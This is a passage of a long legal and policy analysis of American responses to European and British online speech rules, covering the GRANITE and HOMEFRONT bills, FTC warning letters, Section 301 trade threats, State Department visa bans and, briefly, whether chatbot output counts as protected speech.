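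Supporters call the bill's two main parts a shield and a sword. The shield bars American state and federal courts from enforcing a foreign judgment, fine, order or demand made under a "foreign censorship law". The sword lets an American person or company sue the foreign state responsible. The demand need only have been "served or purportedly served", so a notice emailed by Ofcom would count even if email is not a valid way to serve legal papers in the United States.

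A foreign law qualifies as a censorship law if it meets at least one of three descriptions:

- its primary purpose or substantial effect is to restrict or penalise expression;
- it targets expression because of its content, its viewpoint or the identity of the speaker;
- it compels disclosure that would reasonably chill expression.

The law must also be one that would conflict with the First Amendment if an American court recognised it. This condition would decide most disputes. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial clearly conflicts with the First Amendment. British age checks on pornography sites may not, since the Supreme Court upheld similar checks in Texas. Reason's *Foreign regulators are trying to censor Americans online* (2026) points out that Congress is considering online safety bills of its own. If Congress passed one and the courts upheld it, matching British duties would probably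 fall outside the definition.

The bill's test is whether a foreign *law* conflicts with the First Amendment, and some duties in the Online Safety Act probably do while others probably don't. A court would have to decide whether to judge the whole Act or only the section the fine enforces. Judging only the section makes more sense, because otherwise one conflicting section could protect a site from a fine for ignoring child sexual abuse material.

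The right to sue would be useless without a change to the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the law Ofcom relied on to win against 4chan. H.R. 10174 therefore adds an exception for lawsuits brought under the new section. A successful plaintiff would get only a declaration that the fine or order is unenforceable in the United States. The bill provides no damages and no way to seize a foreign government's property.

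Byrne would prefer large damages but thinks a bill without them has a better chance in Congress. He expects the lawsuits to deter regulators anyway, because defending one is expensive and embarrassing. But a regulator facing no damages could ignore the suit and let the court rule against it. The deterrent would be weak unless regulators cared a good deal about what American judges said about them.

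### Wyoming's bill and the HOMEFRONT Act

Wyoming's HB 70, which Byrne co-wrote, was much harsher. It would have allowed damages of at least $1 million per violation, or 10% of annual US-related revenue if that was more. According to Allaire, courts would have had to presume any foreign censorship law unconstitutional unless the foreign regulator showed by "clear and convincing evidence" that it passed the strictest constitutional test. Any American whose posts were stored on a server in Wyoming could have sued.

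However, a state cannot remove an immunity that federal law grants, and HB 70 did not try to. *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act*, by the free-market Washington think tank R Street, concludes that a lawsuit under the bill would almost certainly have failed once the foreign government claimed immunity. R Street thought the shield would survive, since a state may decide which foreign judgments its own courts enforce and what its employees do. Wyoming's legislators seem to have reached the same conclusion, because their draft for 2027 keeps the shield and drops the right to sue.

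Representative Warren Davidson's HOMEFRONT Act, introduced on 8 September 2026, restores some of what Rulli left out. A plaintiff could win an injunction, legal fees and $25,000 in damages. The bill would also stop American officials from helping foreign governments investigate or punish speech that the First Amendment protects, and would bar extradition for such speech. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a public database of American speech that foreign laws had targeted.

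HOMEFRONT may not cover the fines that prompted it. Byrne (2026) points out in *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act* that the bill's list of foreign measures includes fines and administrative actions but ends with "issued by a foreign court". Ofcom and the European Commission are not courts. A judge might apply those words only to the last item on the list, since courts don't normally take administrative actions, but a bill aimed at regulators should not depend on that reading. Byrne suggests adding "or a foreign state".

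He is less reliable on the bill's origins. Two clauses closely follow ones in the SPEECH Act, though he describes them as completely new to the debate. One protects online services from judgments inconsistent with Section 230, and the other lets a company defend itself abroad without losing its protection at home. The Section 230 clause would matter a great deal to platforms because it could protect them even when the First Amendment does not protect the post. Suppose a foreign court fines Facebook for leaving up a user's threat of violence. The First Amendment does not protect a true threat, but Section 230 usually protects the company that hosts one.

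| Bill | Shield | Right to sue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRANITE Act (H.R. 10174, S. 5478) | Courts | Declaration only | House bill before the Judiciary Committee |
| HOMEFRONT Act | Courts, officials, extradition | Declaration, injunction, fees and $25,000 | Introduced in the House |
| Wyoming HB 70 | Courts, officials, extradition | Damages of at least $1 million | Passed the state House 46–12 in February, then ran out of time in the Senate |
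| Wyoming draft for 2027 | Courts, officials, extradition | None | In committee |
| West Virginia GRANITE Act | Included | Remedy not specified | Died in committee |
| New Hampshire GRANITE Act | Courts, officials | None | Filed for the 2027 session |

Most of these details come from Byrne's (2026) running list of bills. The New Hampshire bill follows a model adopted in July 2026 by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative network of state legislators and companies.

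The federal bills have support inside the administration. Sarah Rogers, the State Department official who runs the grant programme for European groups, said in late 2025 that the government was working on a federal version, according to Reason (2026). But this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Whom the GRANITE Act would help

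An American forum with no staff, servers or money abroad could sue under the GRANITE Act if Ofcom fined it £20,000 for refusing to hand over a risk assessment. It could argue that the demand would chill speech by making the forum take positions on which lawful posts are harmful, and cite *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which a federal appeals court objected to a similar duty in California. If the judge agreed, the forum would get its declaration.

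Ofcom can then no longer hope to collect in the United States, though American courts would probably have refused to help anyway, because they do not enforce foreign penalties. The fine remains a debt in Britain, and Ofcom can still ask a British court to block the site. The forum gains certainty early, because it could sue as soon as the first notice arrived, whereas 4chan has to wait for Ofcom to try to collect before an American judge will rule on its speech rights. The forum's owner could also show the ruling to a nervous bank or web host.

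The forum might lose if Ofcom had asked only for its annual revenue, because disclosing that figure seems unlikely to chill speech. Even then, it would probably never have to pay, for the same reason as before.

Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, member states enforce Commission fines through their ordinary civil procedure. If the Commission fined a platform €120 million under the DSA, and the platform ran its European business through an Irish subsidiary, as X does, an Irish court could let officials seize the subsidiary's money without American approval. The SPEECH Act counts a company as a "United States person" if it is incorporated in the United States or operates mainly from there. If the GRANITE Act uses the same definition, the Irish subsidiary could not sue. The parent company might be able to if the Commission had also addressed the decision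 to it, but a declaration would protect only its American assets.

Alexandersson (2026) reaches much the same conclusion in *GRANITE ACT*, an article for the Swedish digital-rights site Femte juli. The bill could help a small site that is willing to give up the European market, but Meta, Google and Apple earn too much there to leave. They would still have to obey the rules, block some content in Europe or build separate systems. Byrne accepts that global companies would have to consider selling their European operations to benefit fully from the shield, but few are likely to sell just to avoid a fine.

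X's fine might not qualify even if X had no European assets. NetChoice's *Guarding American Speech From Foreign Censors* uses the fine as its leading example of foreign censorship, but concedes that the breaches "weren't really about 'content' in the traditional sense". X could try the third description, because the duties to open an advertising archive and give researchers data compel disclosure, but it would have to explain how those disclosures chill anyone's speech.

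It is also unclear whether H.R. 10174 covers the European Commission, because the bill refers to laws and fines of a "foreign state" and the EU is not a state. Wyoming's bill avoided the problem by adding international organisations. In *European Community v. RJR Nabisco* (2014), a federal appeals court in New York treated the EU's predecessor as an agency of foreign states. That reading would bring the Commission within the bill, but other courts need not follow it.

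Allaire also objects that a separate statute protects international organisations from lawsuits, and that Congress would probably have to amend it too. But in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that such organisations generally have the same immunity that foreign governments have when the lawsuit is filed. A new exception for governments could therefore apply to them automatically. The sponsors could remove most of the doubt by naming international organisations in the bill.

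### Would the definition cover AI rules?

Byrne thinks the word "expression" includes the development of AI models, and he lists the EU AI Act among the free-speech defeats the bill should counter. The bill's wording partly supports him, but it applies to few of the AI Act's duties. Whether AI output is speech at all is a separate question.

The AI Act requires companies that make image generators to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. This duty applies whatever a picture shows, and the picture remains available. A company would have to argue that the mark compels disclosure and so discourages people from making pictures, but a mark that viewers can't see seems unlikely to discourage them. A political satirist who has to put a visible label on a fake video of a president has a better argument, although the Act relaxes that duty for obvious satire. Since *Zauderer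 v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), American courts have also often upheld rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell.

Makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. This is compelled disclosure, but a company is more likely to fear that the summary will reveal trade secrets or attract copyright lawsuits, and those concerns have little to do with speech.

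The risk assessments for the most powerful models are more open to a free-speech challenge, because the Code of Practice lists "harmful manipulation" among the dangers to assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company could argue, as NetChoice did in California, that the government is making it judge which persuasion is harmful. That argument would not work against a duty to test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon.

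Even a good argument would be of little use to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because all three have offices in Dublin and are therefore in the same position as the platform with the Irish subsidiary.

### What the bills would add to existing law

*Matusevitch* and the rule against enforcing foreign penalties already give American courts grounds to refuse foreign judgments, and Byrne himself describes the shield as confirming what judges have decided. The trade body NetChoice is therefore wrong to warn that without a statute "nothing stops" such judgments from reaching American courtrooms.

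A better argument for a statute is that most people who receive a letter threatening fines and prison do not know the case law and cannot afford a lawyer to explain it. Byrne told Reason in January that some companies would comply simply "because the letters are scary". The Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026) said in a press release that Ofcom issued 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses, and that almost all recipients "quietly complied". The disclosure it cites gives only the number of notices, so the share that complied is unknown. Even so, a short federal law would be easier for a small site to rely on than a set of old judgments.

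The shield would also change the law for private lawsuits. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a British campaigner for children's safety online, has proposed letting individuals sue over online harms, according to Byrne. Compensation for a victim is not a penalty, so the rule against foreign penalties would not stop a British claimant from collecting it in the United States. The SPEECH Act would block collection only if the case was about defamation. The American website could still rely on the First Amendment, as Matusevitch did, but a statute would make the outcome much more predictable.

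Several think tanks support the federal bill for its restraint. R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* praises the bill for leaving out damages. It compares Wyoming's million-dollar awards with an Illinois privacy law that led to many lawsuits by people who had suffered no actual harm. R Street still has doubts about private lawsuits, and earlier suggested that Americans report foreign demands to a federal agency, which could sue on their behalf. In *The GRANITE Act*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) also describes the relief as targeted and says the bill would protect Americans whatever their politics.

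The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, combines arguments about speech and commerce. Writing for ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues in *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* that other countries will copy European laws if the United States does not respond to the fines. She also complains that the fines drain money from American innovation. That complaint would apply equally to a tax, and the GRANITE Act is not designed to address it.

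Nagrath also raises reciprocity. Wyoming's bill would have let plaintiffs sue individual foreign officials, and she warns that American policymakers would not want to face such lawsuits in foreign courts over routine work. The federal GRANITE Act avoids this by allowing lawsuits only against foreign states and their agencies. Other countries could still respond in kind. Britain, for example, could let non-American companies fined by American regulators sue those regulators in London.

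Britain and the EU have had laws to block American law for decades. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 stops British courts from enforcing American awards of triple damages, and lets some defendants sue to recover part of what they paid. An EU regulation of 1996 does something similar for certain American sanctions. When Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the regulation forbade European companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total pulled out of a large Iranian gas project anyway, because it could not risk losing access to American banks. A GRANITE Act would probably not change what Meta does in Europe, because Meta likewise could not risk losing its business there.

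The bill also would not stop platforms from changing their worldwide rules to suit European regulators. R Street cites this practice, which the House Judiciary Committee documented, as a reason to pass the bill. But when TikTok rewrote its guidelines, it was complying with the DSA, not resisting an order that a court could declare unenforceable.

### The Federal Trade Commission's letters

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has challenged that practice. On 21 August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Signal and X. He warned that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy foreign governments. He named the DSA, the Online Safety Act and Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, a surveillance law under which Britain had reportedly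 ordered Apple to open up encrypted backups.

Ferguson relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The deception argument is strong, because a company that promises end-to-end encryption and secretly weakens it for a foreign government has misled its customers, whatever the government's reason for asking. The FTC had used the same law against Zoom in 2020 over false claims about encryption.

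His argument about speech is weaker. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A platform that openly applies one set of rules worldwide could answer that users know the rules and can use another service. It could also rely on the First Amendment. *Moody* and *Zhang v. Baidu* both treat a company's choices about what to carry as its own speech, so an American agency that punished a platform for removing too much would be regulating speech.

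The letters were warnings and did not change the law. They may still give a cautious company a reason to apply European rules only in Europe, which both the DSA and Ferguson's interpretation of American law allow. If it expects trouble from regulators on both sides of the Atlantic, it may decide that separate systems are worth the cost.

The JAWBONE Act, a bill about American officials, has moved further than either GRANITE or HOMEFRONT. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2026. It would let people sue federal agencies and officials who coerce platforms, broadcasters or AI providers into suppressing lawful speech. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, plaintiffs could seek damages even if the pressure failed. That would make cases like *Murthy* somewhat easier to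 bring, although plaintiffs would still have to show some injury.

The committee approved the bill on 16 September, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*. The bill would cover a threat like the one Brendan Carr made over Jimmy Kimmel's programme, but probably not Ferguson's letters, because he was pressing companies to remove less speech.

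## How do trade threats and visa bans carry the free-speech argument?

The bills in Congress and the FTC's letters concern what happens inside the United States, but President Trump and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, can also press European governments directly through tariffs, embassies and entry bans. The State Department has based its case on claims of censorship. Trade officials have mostly complained about fines, taxes and unequal treatment, even shortly after a dispute over speech.

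### How a speech complaint becomes a trade complaint

Trade negotiators call a rule a non-tariff barrier if it makes sales harder for foreign companies without taxing imports. A food standard that only local farmers meet is an example. An official who dislikes the DSA on free-speech grounds can call it a barrier too, because platforms pay to comply with it and risk fines if they don't. If most of the affected companies are American, the official can add that the law discriminates.

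Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government turn such a complaint into a tariff. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), headed by Jamieson Greer, opens an investigation, asks the foreign government for talks and invites public comments. It must then decide whether the foreign practice is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory, and whether it burdens American commerce. A practice can be "unreasonable" even if it breaks no trade agreement. If the practice meets both conditions, USTR may put tariffs on the country's goods or fees and restrictions on its services.

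Suppose the European Commission fined YouTube for doing too little about misleading but lawful videos, and YouTube then recommended fewer of them everywhere. An American who wanted to see those videos would have a speech complaint. The US Trade Representative would need a commercial complaint, such as the fine or the cost of moderators, and might respond with a tariff on French wine. The EU could settle that dispute by lowering the fine and keeping the rule, which might satisfy YouTube but wouldn't help the viewer.

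USTR has included a speech complaint in at least one Section 301 case, against Brazil. When it opened the investigation in July 2025, it suggested that Brazil was retaliating against American social media companies for failing to censor political speech. The case also covered payment services, ethanol and illegal deforestation. Two weeks later, Trump added a 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods under an emergency-powers law, and his order cited Brazilian demands that American platforms censor their users. His threats against Europe have relied much less on free-speech arguments.

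### The February 2025 memorandum

Trump set out his policy on foreign digital rules on 21 February 2025, a week after Vance's speech in Munich, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). Most of it is about money. He objected to digital services taxes, which several countries charge on large technology firms' revenue, and to laws that make American streaming services pay for local productions. He promised tariffs in response to foreign fines, taxes and other burdens that were discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to take money or intellectual property from American companies.

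The one paragraph on speech applies only to Britain and the EU countries. In it, Trump told the Treasury, the Commerce Department and USTR to investigate whether any practice there had "the effect of requiring or incentivizing" American companies to run or develop their products in ways that undermine freedom of speech "or otherwise moderate content". The word "incentivizing" covers the argument that the House Judiciary Committee later made about TikTok's worldwide rules, which no European official had ordered TikTok to change. But the last phrase is broad enough that it would also cover the removal of child sexual abuse material, which American law doesn't protect either.

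The three departments had to report their findings and recommend a response. Trump gave them four things to weigh when choosing tariffs, all concerning taxes, growth, intellectual property or competitiveness, and harm to speech was not among them. The memorandum doesn't mention AI, although a chatbot would count as one of a company's products.

### What the trade deals cover

Trump and Ursula von der Leyen agreed the outline of a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025. The two sides published the terms on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). The US accepted a 15% ceiling on tariffs for most European goods, and the EU promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods.

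In the short passage on digital rules, both sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The EU also confirmed it would not introduce network usage fees, which European telecoms companies wanted to charge large online services for carrying their traffic. The word "unjustified" made it easier for both sides to sign, since Washington could consider the DSA an unjustified barrier while the Commission insisted its digital laws were not part of the bargain. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, points out that the framework is not legally binding.

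Five days after the Commission fined X in December 2025, Greer said the agreement contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The agreement's published commitment on unjustified barriers is vaguer.

Speech came up less formally in the British negotiations. In the spring of 2025 the State Department took an interest in the trial of an anti-abortion campaigner accused of breaching a protest-free zone around a clinic in Bournemouth. The *Telegraph* quoted someone familiar with the trade talks who wanted "no free trade without free speech". British ministers denied that the case was part of the talks. The outline trade agreement the two governments announced in May made no changes to the Online Safety Act.

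In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the American and British governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding plan to cooperate on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. In December, newspapers reported that Washington had paused it. Most reports attributed the pause to disputes over British food standards and the digital services tax, but some also mentioned the Online Safety Act and American worries that it would restrict chatbots. The reports relied on unnamed officials, so they don't establish how much the Act mattered. The British government said it was still talking to Washington.

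### The threats of 2025

Four days after the joint statement with the EU, Trump threatened every country that kept digital taxes or regulations with extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports. He called the rules discriminatory and complained that they gave China's largest technology companies "a complete pass". He was wrong about the DSA, since the Commission had already opened investigations of TikTok and AliExpress under it. In September the EU fined Google about $3.5 billion for favouring its own advertising technology, and Trump responded by threatening a Section 301 investigation, according to The Washington Times (2025).

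On 16 December, eleven days after the fine on X, USTR threatened European companies by name. TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers* lists nine: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. USTR complained of European "lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives" and warned it could respond with fees or restrictions on foreign services. An unnamed source said USTR was also preparing a Section 301 case, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

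A Commission spokesperson replied that EU technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies". The rules don't depend on nationality, but the strictest ones depend on size, and the largest technology companies are mostly American. At the end of 2025, five of the seven companies subject to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, were American. Whether that amounts to trade discrimination is a separate question from whether anyone lost the right to speak.

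| Official text from 2025 | Speech | Market access | Taxes | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's memorandum, 21 February | Yes, for the EU and Britain | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU–US joint statement, 21 August | No | Yes | Customs duties only | Purchases of AI chips |
| Trump's threat, 25 August | No | Yes | Yes | No, but it covers chip exports |
| USTR's threat, 16 December | No | Yes | Yes | No, but it names Mistral, which makes AI models |

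The December threat is the most surprising of the four because USTR complained about the treatment of service providers, even though Rubio had called the fine on X an act of censorship. The wording of Section 301 may explain this, since officials who expect to bring a case need evidence of commercial harm. A commercial complaint is also easier to settle. The Commission can negotiate over the size and timing of fines, but would find it much harder to admit that it had traded away rules on what Europeans may publish.

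### Tariffs and digital rules in 2026

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's largest tariffs does not authorise tariffs. That law had let him impose a tariff on Brazil within weeks of complaining about censorship. Section 301 is slower because officials have to investigate and hear comments. They also have to restate any speech complaint as a commercial one.

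Trump put a temporary 10% tax on imports from around the world while USTR prepared replacements. In March it opened two investigations covering 59 countries and the EU, as Townsend, Lo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opportunity to Comment on Foreign Trade Practices with New Tariffs Looming*. One concerned goods made with forced labour and the other excess manufacturing capacity, so neither was about digital rules.

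These changes unsettled the deal with the EU. The Commission estimated in March that 7% of EU exports faced tariffs above the agreed 15% ceiling, according to Euronews (2026). The European Parliament, which had stopped work on the deal because Trump had threatened tariffs in a dispute over Greenland, approved it in June by 440 votes to 151. According to Stan's *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (2026), the vote left open whether the DSA and the Digital Markets Act would survive American pressure. The member states' governments then adopted the two regulations that carry out the EU's tariff promises, according to EUbusiness's *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026).

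Greer kept raising digital regulation separately. In April he told a congressional committee that he hoped to see "outcomes" on it from the EU, South Korea and Australia, The Korea Times (2026) reported. That month he also confirmed that he was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) proposes investigating that law if the talks fail, and bases its case on discrimination rather than censorship. Taxes remained a separate grievance, and Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

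In July a Section 301 case on digital rules seemed close. Twenty-five members of Congress urged Trump to open trade investigations (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They wanted an investigation to cover the Digital Services Act as well as the Digital Markets Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

Two days after those reports, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google had favoured its own services in search results and restricted businesses on Google Play that wanted to point customers to other, often cheaper, places to buy. Greer responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026),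 accusing the Commission of forcing Google to hand over technology and of endangering users' privacy.

Trump announced the next day that the United States would investigate the "ROBBING" of American companies, and predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed". *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) quotes his post at length, and the quoted passages concern money. Three days later, TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) described the formal steps as still to come. USTR does not appear to have opened a formal Section 301 case on the DSA or the Digital Markets Act by early December.

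American pressure also extended to laws with no connection to technology. CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) reports that in August the United States urged the EU to ease rules that make large firms responsible for environmental and social harm in their supply chains. The United States made the same argument about non-tariff barriers there, but nobody presents that request as a defence of free speech.

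On 25 November USTR proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including a 15% rate for the EU, citing "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing (USTR, 2026). Feng (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the finding against the EU concerned its export financing. The proposed rate equals the ceiling in the 2025 deal, so USTR seems to want to keep the existing tariff on a new legal basis. It plans a hearing on 25 January 2027.

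Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called the findings absurd and accused Trump of using tariffs to force more concessions from trading partners. If he is right, digital rules could still come up in negotiations, even though the tariffs do not legally depend on them. Greer joined EU trade ministers by video on 30 November to discuss transatlantic trade, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026).

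### The instruction to embassies

The State Department has been much more direct about speech. In the August 2025 cable on the DSA, which Reuters saw, Rubio told American diplomats in Europe to build support for repealing or amending the law. He also told them to meet regularly with governments and digital regulators and to look into alleged censorship, giving priority to cases that affected American citizens and companies.

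The method was ordinary, since embassies often lobby against foreign laws that cost their country's businesses money. But the cable's aims went beyond protecting Americans, because it also covered national laws that restrict online expression. If a diplomat persuaded Germany to legalise a kind of post it now punishes, Germans would gain most. An American may sincerely want that, but it is a different aim from stopping European censorship of Americans.

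The Commission rejected the charge of censorship and said freedom of expression was central to the DSA. Later that month, Reuters reported that the State Department was considering sanctions, probably visa restrictions, against officials responsible for the law.

### The visa policy

Rubio already had a policy he could use. In *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*, Rubio (2025) accused foreign officials of "flagrant censorship actions" against American companies and residents over whom they had no authority. He objected to arrest warrants over posts written in the United States and, as CP24's *US to issue visa bans for foreign nationals who censor Americans* (2025) reports, to foreign officials who "demand that American tech platforms adopt global content moderation policies". An official who enforces the DSA could fit that description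 by asking for worldwide changes.

The visa policy was probably aimed first at someone outside Europe. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *New visa restrictions announced on foreign officials accused of censoring protected expression* (2025) cites a *New York Times* report that the policy seemed aimed at Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court. Moraes had ordered American platforms, including Rumble, to block users, and Rubio revoked his visa in July 2025. Moraes fits the policy's wording well because he could issue binding orders and punish companies that ignored them.

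The legal basis for the visa bans is section 212(a)(3)(C) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans*. The section lets the secretary of state exclude a foreigner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person's entry or activities could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". In July 2026 Rubio also used this flexible power against people linked to what the administration calls "far-left terrorist" groups, JURIST's *Marco Rubio announces visa restriction policy targeting members of ‘far-left terrorist’ groups* (2026) reports.

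Congress wrote some protection for speech into the same section. The secretary may not exclude people for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States, unless he personally determines that admitting them would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest. He cannot override the protection for serving foreign officials, but it covers only exclusions based *solely* on such beliefs, statements or associations. Breton had left office by the time Rubio acted against him, so he would have only the protection that the secretary can override.

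A visa ban is therefore a much simpler way to make the speech argument than a tariff. Rubio does not have to hold a hearing, wait for comments or show that anyone burdened American commerce, and a ban costs American importers nothing.

The department applied the same idea to ordinary workers in December 2025. In a cable reported by Reuters, it told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, had worked in areas such as content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. Officers were to refuse those who had taken part in censoring protected expression in the United States. Someone who had removed posts for Facebook under the company's own rules could come under suspicion, although the Supreme Court in *Moody* treated a platform's moderation as a form of expression.

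### Breton and four campaigners

On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans, accusing them of leading "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" to suppress American viewpoints. Rubio described them as "radical" activists and "weaponized" organisations (Hussein, 2025, *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms*). Thierry Breton was the only former regulator among them. Sarah Rogers called him the mastermind of the DSA and cited his 2024 letter to Musk.

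The other four lead campaign groups:

- Imran Ahmed heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which publishes research on hateful and false content. Rogers cited a CCDH report that had urged platforms to remove twelve prominent opponents of vaccines, among them Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who later became Trump's health secretary.
- Clare Melford heads the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates news sites for advertisers. Rogers accused it of using American public money to blacklist American media.
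- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon run HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse and is a trusted flagger under the DSA.

None of these four could order a platform to delete anything. CCDH publishes reports and lobbies governments, and the Global Disinformation Index depends on advertisers who choose to use its ratings. HateAid has more influence because platforms must give priority to its notices, but the platforms still decide what to do about a post. "Coerce" fits the campaigners only if it includes persuading someone else, such as a regulator or an advertiser, to pressure a platform.

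Breton fits the visa policy better, since he wrote to Musk while he was in charge of enforcing the DSA against X. But the policy concerns censorship of expression in the United States, and his letter led to none.

The Commission condemned the bans and said it would act quickly, if necessary, to defend its right to make its own rules. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called them intimidation aimed at Europe's digital sovereignty. Breton asked whether Senator Joseph McCarthy's "witch hunt" of the 1950s had returned. The British government was more cautious. It accepted that every country may set its own visa rules, but said it supported the laws and institutions that try to keep the most harmful content off the internet.

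Rubio said he was ready to add names to the visa-ban list if other foreigners did not change course. For a serving official at the Commission or Ofcom, this threat was more personal than a tariff. A ban could stop the official from visiting relatives or attending a conference in the United States, whereas a tariff falls on exporters who have nothing to do with the DSA.

### The lawsuits

Ahmed had more to lose than the others because the policy could lead to his arrest and deportation. He is a British citizen, but he lives in the United States as a lawful permanent resident and has an American wife and child. He sued in federal court in New York on 24 December 2025, arguing that the government was punishing him for his speech and denying him due process. The next day Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him, but did not decide at that stage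 whether the policy was lawful.

People outside the country would have a much weaker case. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal to admit Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The academics argued that they had a First Amendment right to hear him in person. The Court held that if the government gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, judges will not weigh it against the academics' interest. An American university that invited Breton to lecture would face the same rule.

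Residents can cite better precedents. In September 2025, in a case about pro-Palestinian students and academics, a federal judge in Boston ruled that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same speech rights as citizens. The government disputes that, and other courts need not follow the ruling. In 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study online platforms, challenged the visa policy more broadly, arguing that it deters researchers in the United States from doing their work.

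### Do the bans themselves burden speech?

Critics of the bans object that the administration is punishing advocacy in the name of free speech. The First Amendment would protect an American who published CCDH's reports or called for stricter moderation. X sued CCDH after the group's reports on hate speech drove away advertisers, but in 2024 a federal judge, Charles Breyer, dismissed the suit, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X, whose claims were formally about how CCDH had collected its data, appealed.

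The bans could also affect people Rubio never names. A foreign researcher at an American university may hesitate to publish a study of false claims about vaccines if the State Department might later treat it as part of a censorship campaign. Rubio could reduce that fear by stating that research, criticism and lobbying do not count as censorship, and by limiting the policy to people who had used or threatened to use state power. The policy would then still cover Moraes and arguably Breton, but not the four campaigners.

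One of the administration's two answers came after Ahmed sued, when the State Department said that the United States has no obligation to let foreigners enter or live in the country. That is close to the law for people abroad, but it does not answer the objection, because excluding a critic can discourage criticism even when the government has the legal power to do it.

The administration also answers that it is acting against coercion, not opinions. That would be a good answer if the evidence showed that the campaigners had done more than persuade. Rogers pointed to a leaked CCDH document that listed "kill Musk's Twitter" and prompting EU and British regulators to act among the group's priorities. The document shows hostility to an American company and a plan to lobby foreign governments against it. ADF International, the Vienna-based arm of an American legal group, lobbies in Brussels against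 the DSA. If the EU barred Americans for supporting that work, American officials would probably call it censorship.

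## Do speech rights cover chatbots and AI-generated images?

The officials and companies who accuse Europe of censorship have mostly been talking about social media posts. A platform that deletes a post silences its author. But a ChatGPT answer has no author in the ordinary sense, so anyone who calls a chatbot rule censorship has to explain whose speech the rule restricts.

American courts have only begun to consider whether speech rights cover chatbots and AI-generated images. Their answers affect the dispute with Europe even though the First Amendment doesn't bind the EU or Britain. If a chatbot's output isn't speech in the United States, American officials have a much weaker case for calling European rules about it censorship. An American court would also have to decide the question before it could refuse, on First Amendment grounds, to enforce a British fine over something a chatbot wrote.

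### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Suppose a woman in Texas asks ChatGPT whether a vaccine is safe for her daughter, and a government makes OpenAI change how the model answers. OpenAI might have a free-speech claim, the woman might, or neither might.

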